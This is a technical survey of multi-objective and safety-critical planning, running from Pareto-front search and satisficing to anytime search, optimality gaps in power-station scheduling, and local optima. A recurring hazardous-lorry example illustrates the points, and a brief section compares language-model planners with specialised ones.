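Evolutionary search starts with a varied population of whole plans and scores each one on every objective. It favours plans that no other member dominates and, among these, plans whose scores are far from the rest, so that the population spreads along the front. It then makes new plans by combining and randomly altering the favoured ones, and repeats the process many times. The method can use any score that a computer can calculate, but it usually cannot establish whether its final plans are on the true front, only that no other plan it has tried dominates them.

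*Tradeoffs within Representational Behaviors*, by Kewley, Argenta and McGroarty, describes software that controls simulated forces for US Army training. An earlier version combined nine objectives into one score, using weights that people set by hand for each situation. It tended to find variations on one plan. In a route-planning test with three equally weighted objectives (short distance, good cover and keeping to the ordered approach), the 30 top-scoring routes were nearly identical, and the first meaningfully different one ranked 987th. A graph search for undominated routes returned 30 that the team considered useful.

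To position units, the team tried NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm, with 100 plans over 2,500 generations. The test was to place a unit on high ground and away from another friendly unit. Part of the map was flat, so every position there that was far enough from the other unit scored the same, and the algorithm kept only one of them. To a soldier, positions far apart on the map are different plans even if their scores match. The team changed the algorithm to spread plans across the map as well as along the Pareto front, and accepted that some plans would be slightly worse than the best available.

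In a larger test of the new planner, with four units and six objectives, the team compared 50 sets of positions near the Pareto front. Those with high weighted totals tended to have more firepower against the enemy and less cover for the units. This showed that the weights had favored firepower over cover, which could not be seen from the totals alone. The study measured how varied the plans were and how close they were to the Pareto front, but did not test whether they would work in battle.

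### Solving a large problem in parts

In *CHiPS*, Hentges, Budd and colleagues planned missions for an underwater vehicle that should collect as much data as possible from beacons in as little time as possible. The planner has to track where the vehicle is and which beacons it has visited, which makes about 490,000 states with 15 beacons and about 44 trillion with 40.

The method divides the beacons into clusters. For each cluster and each pair of points where the vehicle could enter and leave it, the method computes a set of undominated plans. It then treats each of these plans as a single action in a much smaller problem, and solving that problem determines the order of the clusters and the plan to use in each.

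The clustered method gave little or no advantage with 10 beacons. With 15, it took about a minute, while solving the whole problem at once took 29 minutes in one test and 38 in another. With 40, too many to solve at once, it took between 11 and 35 minutes. In a test based on a real wind farm off the coast of Kent, it was up to 50 times as fast as solving the whole problem at once.

Clustering rules out plans in which the vehicle collects from part of a cluster, goes elsewhere and comes back for the rest. To measure the loss, Hentges and colleagues divided the area under the approximate front by the area under the exact one. The ratio averaged about 99% for the artificial beacon layouts and 94% for the wind farm.

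A planner can achieve such reassuring figures and still miss an important plan. On a graph of time against risk that stops at 75 minutes and a risk of 100, the lorry's plans A, B and C cover 93% of the area that all four plans cover. A planner that missed D would therefore score 93%, even though its safest plan would have more than four times D's risk. The score also depends on where the graph stops. Reporting the largest loss of safety at any given time or cost would be better for safety-critical work.

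The clustered method calculates the average time and reward of each plan exactly. An operator can therefore rely on the figures for the plans it offers, as far as the model is accurate, even if the method has missed a better plan.

Maintenance problems can also be split into smaller problems this way. Ten machine parts, each with three possible conditions, have 59,049 possible combinations. In *New Modelling and Solution Frameworks for Multiple Objectives, Decomposability and Impulsivity*, Fairley, Shone and colleagues (2026) compute a separate front for each part. A second program then picks one repair policy per part to build an approximate front for the whole system. They prove that this program can ignore dominated policies. The system's costs never fall when a part's costs rise, so replacing a dominated policy with one that dominates it cannot make the system worse.

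The proof applies to policies that decide each part's repairs from that part's condition alone. Many safety-critical systems have backups, where a sensible policy might repair one pump sooner because the other has failed. The method excludes such policies. It also uses only some of the policies on each part's front, because policies that no weighting selects, like C, are hard to find.

### Robots that move freely

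A robot on open ground has no fixed list of junctions, so its planner has to generate one. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) adapts a planner that grows a tree of possible paths by trying random movements. The original planner divides the space into small neighbourhoods and keeps only the best path into each. The adapted version keeps a set of undominated paths into each neighbourhood, thinned so that their objective values differ by at least a chosen amount.

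Keeping only one path per neighbourhood can prevent a planner from finding a valid route. In one test, a robot had to find the shortest route through a narrow gap while limiting its exposure to a penalised area. The original planner kept the shortest path to the gap, which used up most of the permitted exposure, and discarded longer ones that could have continued to the goal. It found a valid route in 11% of runs, and it still got stuck when given 300 seconds to search. A version that kept several paths succeeded in all 100 runs.

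The planner for whole fronts comes with a guarantee that improves as the search continues. For each plan on the front that keeps a minimum distance from obstacles, the planner will eventually find one whose cost on every objective is at most

(1 + (δK + ε) / Δ) × the cost of that plan

Here δ is how far the path may stray, K is how quickly the cost changes as the path strays, ε is the cost difference used for thinning, and Δ is the lowest cost of any segment of the path. Smaller values of δ and ε bring the result closer to the true front but make the search slower. The guarantee includes no time limit, so it can't be used to predict how good the front will be after a minute.

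In experiments in a simple setting with two objectives, path length and distance from obstacles, 60-second runs found an average of 50 plans, which covered about 80% of the reference area. In a cluttered setting, a single 30-second run found 124 plans and covered more of the Pareto front than 101 weighted-sum runs of 30 seconds each. Many of the weighted-sum runs were wasted because path length had a much larger range than the other objective and most weights above about 0.5 led to the same path.

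Vielmetti and colleagues extended this approach to robots whose surroundings react to them. They simulated a robot crossing a space with eight adversaries that might start to chase it, and gave each version of the planner two minutes in each of 30 random layouts. Pruning cut the average number of stored partial plans by 99.8%, to 966, and raised the share of the reference area covered by the final plans from 71% to 76%. They compared their planner only with simpler versions of itself because no earlier planner could handle these conditions.

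They also proved a limit on how much risk the pruning can add, but it is too loose to be of much use at the settings they tested. Besides rounding the risk, the planner merges partial plans that lead to similar situations. The extra risk is at most

2(K − 1)Lδ + 0.01

where K is the largest number of segments in a plan, L measures how quickly risk changes between situations and is at least 1, and δ is the merging distance, which was 0.25. If plans may have three segments, the limit is already 1.01, and no probability can be higher than 1 anyway.

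The proof also assumes exact risks, but the planner estimated them by running 256 simulations of each partial plan and counting the failures. A plan that fails once in a thousand runs has about a 77% chance of passing all 256, and the planner then records its risk as zero. Vielmetti and colleagues checked the final plans with 4,096 simulations and found almost the same coverage. This is good evidence that the estimates work for risks of a few per cent, but much rarer disasters need a different method.

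### Disasters too rare to simulate

*Safe Multi-objective Planning with a Posteriori Preferences* (Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly, 2016) presents a planner for conflicting objectives that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible actions through repeated simulation. In each round, it follows a promising branch, adds a new action at the end, simulates what might happen next, and updates the scores along the branch. After many rounds, it returns the undominated plans it has found. These plans include responses to what the system observes as it acts, because its sensors may not reveal everything.

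The team tested it on a robot in a four-by-four grid. The start and goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, with a cliff between them. The ground slopes towards the cliff, so the robot may slip down one square as it moves. The objectives are an efficient journey and a low risk of falling.

When the robot slipped half the time, 100,000 simulations were plenty for the planner to find a safe route with responses to each slip. The team then cut the chance of a slip to one in a million and set the acceptable risk of a fall at one in 100 million. With the same number of simulations, the planner chose the shortest route, which goes up one square, three to the right and down to the goal. This route runs along the edge of the cliff, where a single slip can be fatal. Its risk of a fall was about 100 times the acceptable level.

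In 100,000 simulations, the chance of even one such slip occurring was at most about one in ten. If none occurred, the edge route and a longer route farther from the cliff both appeared to have no risk. The edge route then seemed to dominate because it was shorter, and the planner's estimates justified discarding the safe route.

Running more simulations helps only slowly. The planner needs about 3 million simulations for a 95% chance of seeing one slip. It needs about 300 million simulations without a fall to show with 95% confidence that a route's risk is below one in 100 million, and it would have to repeat this for every route it considers. Eastwood and colleagues note that the industrial standard for safety-related electronics deals with failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour.

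Their solution was to calculate the risk separately. The planner has three models:

- A process model covers the whole task, and the planner simulates it approximately to judge performance.
- A mode model tracks what the system is currently doing, and so which hazards matter.
- One or more risk models calculate the chance of entering a dangerous state, without waiting for it to turn up in a simulation.

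The planner rejects any action whose calculated risk is too high and minimises the remaining risk as one of its objectives. In the cliff test, the risk model could be as simple as three states for the robot's distance from the edge. Using this model, the planner sent the robot up two squares, three to the right and down two. The route takes seven moves instead of five and stays one square farther from the cliff, so the robot would have to slip at least twice to fall.

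The test shows that the planner can use knowledge about a rare hazard, but the team had to supply that knowledge. If they had left the cliff out of the risk models, the planner would have been no safer than before. They say the risk models must be exact or pessimistic, and that building adequate ones for real systems is still an open problem.

Eastwood and colleagues choose among the remaining plans using a rule based on ALARP, the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The rule sorts the plans from safest to riskiest and compares each with the next. It moves to the riskier plan only if staying with the safer one would cost grossly more than the extra safety is worth. They mention £5 million per life saved as a possible cut-off.

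For the lorry, suppose the cut-off is half a minute per journey for each expected death avoided per million journeys. The rule starts at D. Moving to C would save 15 minutes and add 32 expected deaths per million journeys, or about 0.47 minutes per death. That is below the cut-off, so the rule stops and returns D. If the search had not found C, the rule would have compared D directly with B, which saves 30 minutes and adds 40 deaths, or 0.75 minutes per death. It would then have chosen B, which has five times the risk of D. Finding C therefore changes the choice from B to D, even though the rule does not choose C. If an extra plan makes the rule stop too early, the error is always on the safe side, because if every small step passes the test, the whole move does too.

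Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that their planner does not solve the problem of deadlines. The time needed to find a safe plan depends heavily on the problem, and they say this kind of search cannot easily guarantee when it has found one. They suggest that a real-time system may need a predictable fallback, and leave adding one to future work.

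## When the search stops and what it accepts

Most planners have to stop before they have examined every possible plan, and the stopping rule can affect the result as much as the objectives do. A planner can stop when it finds the first plan that meets set thresholds, when it reaches a deadline, when its best plan is proven close enough to the optimum, or when the gain from further search would not justify the effort. Many planners combine these rules.

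### The first plan that meets the thresholds

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed satisficing as an alternative to the economists' model of a person who knows every option and can rank them all. Simon's chooser only sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and stops at the first satisfactory option. If there are several objectives, each has its own threshold and an option must meet them all, so the chooser never has to decide how much of one objective is worth giving up for another, such as minutes for lives.

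Searching for a good enough option also takes much less computing than searching for the best one. Simon estimated that the next 16 moves from the middle of a chess game can be played in about 10²⁴ different ways. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best move, he cut the number of lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions.

Suppose the lorry's operator will accept any plan that takes at most 60 minutes and has a risk of at most 60 expected deaths per million journeys. B (40, 50), C (55, 42) and E (60, 60) all qualify. If the planner finds E first, it stops searching, even though B is both faster and safer.

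The operator can avoid this by searching again for a plan that is at least as good as E on both objectives and better on one. That search finds B or C. Repeating the search from either plan finds nothing, which shows that the plan is on the Pareto front. However, proving that nothing better exists may take longer than finding the plan.

Simon considered the objection that a sensible person wants more than the minimum. Someone who would sell a house for $15,000 finds both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory, but would rather have $25,000. He replied that offers often come one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, and that extra money may matter less once the price is high enough. Neither reply helps the lorry's operator much, because a planner can keep E in memory while it looks for something better, and preventing ten deaths is worth just as much below the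 threshold as above it.

Thresholds can also change. In Simon's account, they rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are hard to find. The search usually ends with an acceptable option because repeated failure lowers the threshold until some option meets it.

The choice of which threshold to relax matters greatly for safety. Suppose no plan meets the operator's initial limits of 60 minutes and a risk of 40. Raising the risk limit to 42 makes C acceptable, while raising the time limit to 70 minutes makes D acceptable, with less than a quarter of C's risk. An operator who raises the risk limit because the search was difficult has accepted more danger for a reason unrelated to safety. Simon also described responding to failure by considering more options. The operator could, for example, look at routes outside the city or a departure in the middle of the night.

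*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than 60 years of research and finds that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they are not. The lorry's risk figures probably fall in between, because accident rates on busy roads are easier to measure than the chance that a leak will reach a school. If the estimates could be wrong by a fifth, the difference between B's risk of 50 and C's 42 means little, and so would a proof that either is exactly optimal.

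### The best plan when time runs out

An anytime algorithm keeps the best plan it has found and searches for a better one until someone interrupts it. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) describes a well-known example, LAMA, which won a track of the 2008 International Planning Competition. Each planner had 30 minutes per task, and lower-cost plans scored higher.

LAMA begins with a greedy search, which extends whichever partial plan seems closest to the goal and gives little weight to the plan's cost so far. Once it has a complete plan, it runs a series of searches that give increasing weight to the cost already incurred. It discards partial plans that cannot lead to a lower cost than the best plan found so far. It stops when time runs out or there is nothing left to search.

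Each of these searches starts again from the beginning. When a search finds a plan, most of the partial plans still on its list are variations on the last few steps. Continuing from that list tends to improve the end of the plan and leave a bad beginning in place.

Richter and Westphal illustrate this with a grid in which an agent can go left or right around an obstacle, and a faulty distance estimate favours the left. The first search goes left and finds a path of length 6. If the search continues from there, its next path also starts to the left and has length 6. If it restarts, it goes right and finds a path of length 5.

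The competition results show how much LAMA gained from extra time. For each of the 270 tasks, a planner's score was the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of its own plan, or zero if it found no plan.

| Time per task | LAMA's total score, out of 270 |
|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 183 |
| 3 minutes | 218 |
| 30 minutes | 227 |

The first tenfold increase in time added 35 points and the second added 9. LAMA found no plan for 19 tasks even with the full half hour. A planner in a safety-critical setting needs a fallback for such cases.

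Extra search time can also be useless. In *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful*, Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati (2011) gave LAMA a travel problem in which passengers had to meet in a central city. Each flight cost 7,000 or 10,000, while boarding or leaving a plane cost 1. With more than about eight passengers, LAMA completed its first, greedy search but none of the later ones.

The team then changed LAMA to rank partial plans by their number of steps but still compare finished plans by cost. This version found the same first plan, then improved it. Its average score on these problems was 83.0%, compared with 70.8% for the original.

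The trouble arose because a flight costs far more than a boarding. A search guided by cost tries thousands of ways to move passengers on and off parked planes before it tries one more flight, because boardings add so little to the total cost. A search guided by the number of steps counts a flight and a boarding equally, so it tries another flight much sooner.

Guiding the search by cost can help. In a woodworking problem, where the costs of different actions were closer together, the original LAMA scored 76.6% and the modified one 64.1%. But Richter and Westphal had also seen cost guidance cause trouble in their own tests. With one of LAMA's two guides switched off, basing the other on costs instead of steps reduced the number of tasks solved from 254 to 224.

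A planner that minimises risk may be prone to the same problem. Most steps of a hazardous journey add almost no risk and a few add a great deal, so the search could spend all its time rearranging the low-risk steps.

### Within a proven distance of the best

Neither thresholds nor a deadline tell the operator how much better another plan might be. Some searches can put a limit on it.

A*, a standard search method, ranks each partial plan n by adding its cost so far, g(n), to an estimate of its remaining cost, h(n). It always extends the plan with the lowest total. If h never overestimates, the first complete plan that A* selects is optimal. But someone who interrupts it before then usually gets no plan. Cushing and colleagues call this the least interruptible kind of search.

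Weighted A* multiplies the estimate by a number w, which is at least 1:

f(n) = g(n) + w · h(n)

A larger w draws the search towards the goal and usually produces a plan sooner. The plan costs at most w times the optimum, and the proof is short. Suppose the search selects a complete plan with cost C, and the optimal cost is C\*. At that moment, some partial plan n that could still grow into an optimal plan is on the search's list. Its true remaining cost is C\* − g(n), and h(n) is no higher than that, so

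f(n) ≤ g(n) + w · (C\* − g(n)) ≤ w · C\*

The search selected the complete plan ahead of n, so C ≤ f(n), and C is therefore at most w · C\*.

If the lorry's planner minimised risk alone with w = 1.5, it could only return a plan with a risk of at most 15, because the lowest-risk plan, D, has a risk of 10. Only D is within that limit. With w = 5, the limit would be 50, and B and C would be allowed too.

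An anytime planner can start with a large w and reduce it. In *A-MHA\**, Natarajan, Saleem and colleagues (2019) tested such a planner on 50 sliding-tile puzzles with 63 tiles. On average, its first solution was guaranteed to cost at most 25 times the optimum. In about four times as long, the planner reduced that limit to 4 times the optimum. The solutions may have been much better, because the guarantee describes only the worst case. LAMA also uses weighted A*, but its cost estimates can be too high, so its weights don't provide such a guarantee.

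Other planners report an optimality gap, the difference between the cost of the plan in hand and a lower bound on the cost of every feasible plan, as a share of the bound:

gap = (cost of the plan − lower bound) / lower bound

If the best plan so far scores 131 and the lower bound is 125, the gap is 4.8% and the optimum lies between the two. In a non-convex problem, the planner usually gets the bound by solving a relaxation. The planner can shrink the gap by finding a better plan or by raising the bound while keeping the same plan, so a plan with a 5% gap may already be optimal.

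### When more thinking costs more than it gains

Suppose a planner's best score improves with time as follows, where lower is better, and each second of delay costs 2 points.

| Time spent (seconds) | Best score so far | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 2 | 152 |
| 2 | 138 | 4 | 142 |
| 4 | 131 | 8 | **139** |
| 8 | 130 | 16 | 146 |

Of these four times, 4 seconds is the best to stop at. Continuing from 2 to 4 seconds improves the score by 7 points and adds a penalty of 4. Continuing to 8 seconds improves it by 1 more point and adds a penalty of 8.

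But when the planner decides whether to stop at 4 seconds, it does not have the results it would find by 8. In his Nobel lecture, Simon discussed the economist George Stigler's theory that buyers search until another look would cost as much as it gains. Simon had derived a similar rule for selling a house. He thought this approach was too demanding for people, who would have to estimate the costs and returns of searching in a situation already too complex for them.

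A computer can do better by recording how its scores improved over time on thousands of earlier problems, as LAMA's results do at 18 seconds, 3 minutes and 30 minutes. But the average can mislead in a particular case. Suppose the planner in the table would have found a plan with a score of 90 after 16 seconds. Its total, including the delay, would have been 122, much better than 139. Nothing in the first 8 seconds indicates this, and a search near a local optimum can stall for a long time before it finds a much better plan.

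A lower bound removes some of this uncertainty. If no plan can score below 125, a planner with a score of 131 can gain at most 6 points, and the penalty for three more seconds of delay would cancel that gain. In general, if the best score so far is S, the lower bound is L, and each second of delay carries a penalty of c, searching for more than (S − L)/c further seconds cannot produce a net gain. The planner can apply this rule without a forecast, although stopping sooner may still be better.

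Simon's 1955 paper includes a calculation for a seller who knows how likely each offer is. Each day's lowest acceptable price should equal the average result of waiting and then choosing well. Suppose a seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000, $20,000 or $30,000, and must sell by the third day. On the last day the seller must take whatever is offered, which averages $20,000. So the lowest acceptable price on the second day is $20,000, and following that rule brings in about $23,300 on average. The seller should therefore accept only $30,000 on the first day.

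Here the thresholds fall because the seller is running out of chances and cannot return to a refused offer. A planner can keep its best plan while it searches, so it loses only time by continuing. The harm from that delay varies widely. Tomorrow's route can take all night to compute with almost no harm, but an ambulance dispatcher who waits a minute for a better plan may do more harm than the better plan prevents.

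### Scheduling power stations

Every day, grid operators decide which power stations will run in each hour of the next day. Starting a station costs money, and once started it may have to stay on for several hours and produce a minimum amount of power. The schedule must meet demand, leave some capacity in reserve and avoid overloading the power lines. Because a station is either on or off, the problem is non-convex.

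Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott described PJM's approach in *A Mixed Integer Programming Solution for Market Clearing and Reliability Analysis* (2005). PJM ran the world's largest wholesale electricity market, with more than 1,100 generating units. It scheduled units for the next day's market, then ran a second calculation to add any needed for reliability. In practice, an optimality gap of 0.1% seemed acceptable for the market and 0.5% for reliability. Streiffert et al. warned that schedules even 1% from the optimum would not withstand scrutiny by market participants, who could review the results.

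The paper gives solution times for several large problems.

| Problem | When the solver was set to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 593 units over 2 days, older solver | 0.1% gap or 30 minutes | ran out of time |
| The same problem, newer solver | 0.1% gap | 6.4 minutes |
| 885 units over 2 days | exact optimum or 10 minutes | 0.02% gap |
| 593 units over 7 days | exact optimum or 30 minutes | 0.34% gap |

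In the seven-day problem, the solver found a schedule that cost $99.9 million, with a gap of 0.44%. It found nothing better in the remaining time, but it raised the lower bound, which cut the gap to 0.34%. The method that PJM was replacing got stuck at a local optimum that cost $119.0 million, or 19% more. The two methods' costs were usually much closer, but the old method could not calculate a gap, so its users had no warning when a schedule was poor.

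The team could also save time by simplifying the model. Using hourly steps for the first two days and steps of two or four hours after that cut the solution time from 22 minutes to 5 and raised the cost by 0.03%. An even coarser model took 2 minutes and produced a schedule that appeared to cost 0.8% less than the hourly one. That was below the proven minimum for the hourly model, so the saving came from the simplification and not from better scheduling. The gap doesn't show this, because it measures only how far a plan is from the best plan in its own model. Simon pointed out that people can satisfice either by finding the best answer to a simplified problem or by finding a good enough answer to a more realistic one.

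Schedules with nearly the same total cost can affect station owners very differently. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren studied this in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (2008), using data from New England's grid operator. In a simplified model of one day with 276 units, they could find the exact optimum, which cost about $8.07 million.

The older method produced 11 schedules that cost between 0.5% and 1.8% more than the optimal schedule. In each of them, between 109 and 141 units earned a different surplus than they would have under the optimal schedule. The cheapest of the 11 cost only about $43,000 more than the optimum, but all 11 raised total payments to generators by at least $284,000. One unit would have received about $639,000 under the optimal schedule but an average of $553,000 under the others.

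Payments can change more than costs because the most expensive unit adjusting its output in an hour generally sets the price for every unit. Replacing that unit with a slightly more expensive one adds little to the system's running cost but changes what everyone pays and receives that hour.

The problem remained at smaller gaps. The newer method's first schedule cost only $398 more than the optimum, a gap of 0.005%, yet the price in one hour was $115 per megawatt-hour instead of $60. Two units with identical costs and limits had the same schedule under the optimum, but different ones under every schedule the solver found on the way to it.

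Sioshansi and colleagues then ran the operator's full model, which went through 38 schedules before it reached the optimum. The 17th had a gap of 0.13%, and its effect on the units' surpluses averaged 4 cents per megawatt-hour. The next four had smaller gaps, but their effects averaged 17 to 20 cents. These figures include top-up payments that ensure no unit runs at a loss over the day. The payments reduced the differences but did not remove them.

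At the time, PJM ran its solver until it reached a time limit or a small enough optimality gap, then used the best schedule found. Most operators had only a few hours to publish a schedule and often had to solve several such problems in that time. Faster computers allow smaller tolerances, but with any tolerance above zero, the solver may still accept any of several schedules that favour different owners. Even an exact optimum may not determine what each owner earns, because two optimal schedules can have the same total cost and still pay the owners differently.

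### A small gap in the score can hide a large risk

The same thing can happen with safety. With 2T + R as the score, A gets 140 and B gets 130, the lowest and best of the five plans. A's score is only 7.7% worse than B's, but its risk is 60% higher. A planner allowed to return any plan within 10% of the optimum could return A, but it could not return D, which has only a fifth of B's risk, because D's score is 15% worse than B's.

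An operator can work out how much risk a tolerance might let in. Let S\* be the optimal score, g the tolerance as a share of S\*, and T_min the shortest possible time. Every plan the planner may accept satisfies 2T + R ≤ (1 + g)S\*, and T is at least T_min, so

R ≤ (1 + g)S\* − 2T_min

For the lorry, S\* is 130 and T_min is 30. A tolerance of 7.7% allows a risk of up to 80, which is A's risk. Tightening the tolerance to 1% lowers that limit only to 71.3, which is still 43% more than B's risk. No plan in the example has that risk and a score within 1% of S\*, but a planner that has not examined every plan cannot rule one out.

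The percentage gap also depends on what else the score includes. If every plan included an extra hour for loading, A would score 260 and B 250. The gap would fall from 7.7% to 4%, but A would still cause 30 more expected deaths per million journeys. At PJM, one two-day problem had a total value of about $260 million, so even the 0.1% tolerance amounted to about $260,000.

It is safer to set a limit on risk and apply the tolerance only to time. If the risk must be at most 45, the quickest plan is C, at 55 minutes. With a tolerance of 10%, the search can then stop early at a plan that takes up to 60.5 minutes, but it cannot accept one with a risk above 45.

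If the operator prefers a combined score, the planner can report a separate lower bound on risk. For example, suppose it offers plan A and has proved that every plan of up to 70 minutes has a risk of at least 9. The operator would know that A's risk of 80 might be far above the lowest available, and could decide to keep searching.

### Plans from language models

Unlike these search programs, a language model stops when it has finished writing out its reasoning and then a plan, or when it reaches a length limit. It provides no lower bound, and its plan may break the rules of the task. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every plan through a separate checking program and discarded those that failed.

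They also replaced every name in the tasks with a random string to test whether the models relied on familiar words. The change doesn't affect specialised planners, which don't use the meaning of names.

| System | Tasks solved, out of 360 | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best specialised planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
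| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Results differed widely between types of task, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one group, while the best specialised planner solved 30. Of the 45 tasks that involved planning for rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and the specialised planner solved 31.

A valid plan may still be wasteful. In the block-stacking tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks, which can take far more moves than necessary. Suppose a tower of 100 blocks is correct except that the top block should be on the table. One move is enough, but taking the whole tower apart and restacking the other 99 blocks takes 197.

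Corrêa and colleagues knew of no method that guarantees an optimal plan using only a language model. They wrote that specialised planners still had a decisive advantage when a task required the shortest plan. But a separate solver can calculate a lower bound for the task, and anyone can then work out the gap for the language model's plan.

Deadlines are another difficulty. The specialised planners typically solved tasks within seconds on a single processor core, while the language models needed large computing clusters and far more time and energy. Such delays may be acceptable when planning a route the day before, but not for a driverless car in traffic.

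## How a search gets stuck at a local optimum, and how much it costs

Many planners use local search, making small changes to a plan until no neighbouring plan scores better. This is fast because the planner scores only a few plans at each step, but the starting point can determine the result.

### A stepwise search on the lorry's plans

Suppose the lorry's operator scores plans by 2T + R, where lower is better, and the planner lists the four undominated plans in order of risk. At each step the search can move one place up or down the list, but only to a plan with a lower score.

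| Plan | Risk R | Score 2T + R | Neighbours | Next step of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 150 | C | stops |
| C | 42 | 152 | D and B | moves to B or D |
| B | 50 | **130** | C and A | stops |
| A | 80 | 140 | B | moves to B |

A search that starts at A moves to B, the best of the four, and stops there. One that starts at D stops at once, because D's only neighbour, C, scores 2 points worse. Both of C's neighbours are better than C, so a search that starts at C goes to B if it always takes the better neighbour, but may go to D and stay there if it takes the first improvement it finds.

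A local optimum scores worse than the optimal plan, but it isn't always more dangerous. The search from D has failed by the operator's own measure, since the operator loses 30 minutes per journey compared with the optimal plan, but the people along the route face only a fifth of the risk.

The opposite can happen if the operator gives safety more weight. With T + R as the score, D is the best plan. A search from A moves to B and stops there because C is 7 points worse, so it returns a plan with five times the risk of D.

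In both cases C is the barrier. When w, the weight on time, is between 8/15 and 32/15, B and D both score better than C, and a search that reaches either of them stays there. Outside that range, the search reaches the best plan from any start. C is a barrier because it lies above the straight line between B and D, which is also why no weight ever selects it.

Whether a search gets stuck also depends on which plans are listed as neighbours. E takes 60 minutes with a risk of 60, so it scores 180 under 2T + R. If the planner had left E in the list, it would sit between B and A, and a search starting from A would stop immediately at A, the riskiest plan of all. Removing E, which nobody would choose, is enough to let the search move past A. In the earlier version of this example, where the search changed one stretch of road at a time, it could not get from C to D at all.

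### Where local optima come from

Limits can split the feasible plans into separate regions. *Local Solutions of the Optimal Power Flow Problem* (Bukhsh, Grothey and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of a power line with a generator at one end and a customer at the other. The voltage at each end must stay within 5% of its normal value, and two separate ranges of settings meet this limit. In the better range, the generator has to produce about 439 megawatts. In the other, the line wastes more power, so the generator has to produce at least 453 megawatts, which costs 3% more.

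A search that moves in small steps can't get from one range to the other without letting the generator's voltage fall slightly below the permitted minimum of 95% of normal. If the engineers lowered that limit to just under 94.8%, the two ranges would join and the local optimum would disappear. Whenever limits split the feasible plans into separate regions like this, the best plan in each region is a local optimum, so there are at least as many local optima as regions.

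A search can also get stuck when the feasible region isn't split. Bukhsh and colleagues found that the local optima in two of their larger networks could be connected by continuous paths that stayed within every limit. A local search still can't follow such a path, because the cost has to rise before it falls.

Obstacles have a similar effect on routes. A robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right, and small adjustments can't turn one path into the other without making it pass through the pillar. Each side has its own best path. Ten separate pillars can create 1,024 combinations of left and right, each with its own best path.

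In *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets*, Pries, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2026) placed a U-shaped obstacle between a robot's start and its goal, and used a straight line as the first guess for the path. The line ran into the hollow of the obstacle. A standard method then adjusted the path step by step to improve its objective value and reduce its overlap with the obstacle. To get out, the path would have had to become longer and overlap more for a while, so the method stopped inside the hollow with an infeasible path. The team's own method started from the same line and found a feasible route around the obstacle, because it also checks at each step how the regions of free space connect.

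In a second test, the robot was already moving at the start and had to pass through a wall with several openings. Two methods began with the shortest path through the wall and kept to the opening it used, which led to sharp turns. A third chose its opening with a simplified model of the robot's motion and found a smoother path, but not the best one. Only the team's method matched the global optimum, which they had computed separately. They designed both tests to expose weaknesses in existing methods, so the results don't measure how often real robots get stuck. Their own method also isn't guaranteed to find the best path in every case.

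A local optimum looks like a success. Bukhsh and colleagues consider an infeasible result less serious, because the user will notice it and restart the search from a different point. But a car with a tenth of a second to plan may not have time for a second attempt.

Power grids can also get stuck at a local optimum. Where power lines form a ring, some power can circulate around it without reaching any customer. Bukhsh and colleagues built a ring of 22 junctions, with generators and customers alternating, in which a circulating flow raised the cost by 31%. The operator can't remove this flow gradually without breaking the operating limits, because one line would have to pass through the point where it wastes the most power. When the team relaxed the voltage limits from 5% to 10%, a stronger circulating flow also became possible, with a cost 132% above the lowest.

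On-off decisions are another common source of local optima. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts. Station X can supply all of it and costs £10,000 a day to run, whatever its output. Stations Y and Z can supply 50 megawatts each and cost £4,000 a day each. The best plan is to run Y and Z, which costs £8,000 a day. A search that starts with only X running will never find this plan if it switches one station at a time and rejects any change that raises the cost or leaves the town short of power. Adding Y or Z raises the cost to £14,000, and switching X off leaves the town without power. The search has to switch all three stations at once to save £2,000 a day.

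### Local optima with several objectives

A planner with several objectives can compare plans by dominance instead of by a single score. A plan is then locally optimal if no neighbour dominates it. Plans A, B, C and D are all locally optimal in this sense, although C is not a local optimum under 2T + R because both of its neighbours score better.

The reverse cannot happen, because a neighbour that dominated a plan would also score better under any positive weights. Every local optimum of a weighted sum therefore also passes the dominance test.

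A whole set of plans can pass the test and still be inferior. Suppose the city opens a road along the south bank of its river, which adds three possible plans for the lorry.

| South-bank plan | Time T (minutes) | Risk R (expected deaths per million journeys) | Plan that dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 45 | 60 | B |
| Q | 60 | 48 | C |
| R | 75 | 30 | D |

None of the three dominates another. If crossing the river means changing several stretches of road at once, a search that starts on the south bank and changes one stretch at a time will find only these three and return them as a Pareto front. The operator might then weigh Q's 15 extra minutes against the 12 deaths per million journeys it prevents compared with P, even though C is both quicker and safer than Q. The operator can't see the mistake from the three plans alone, because they offer the same kind of trade-off as a true front.

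Adding objectives makes it easier to get stuck in this sense. If a random change is equally likely to improve or worsen each objective, independently of the others, it has a 1 in 4 chance of improving both objectives when there are two, and a 1 in 64 chance of improving all of them when there are six. A search that moves only to dominating neighbours will therefore often stop early. Planners that keep a population of plans avoid this by also keeping neighbours that are better on some objectives and worse on others, but the whole population can still end up on the south bank.

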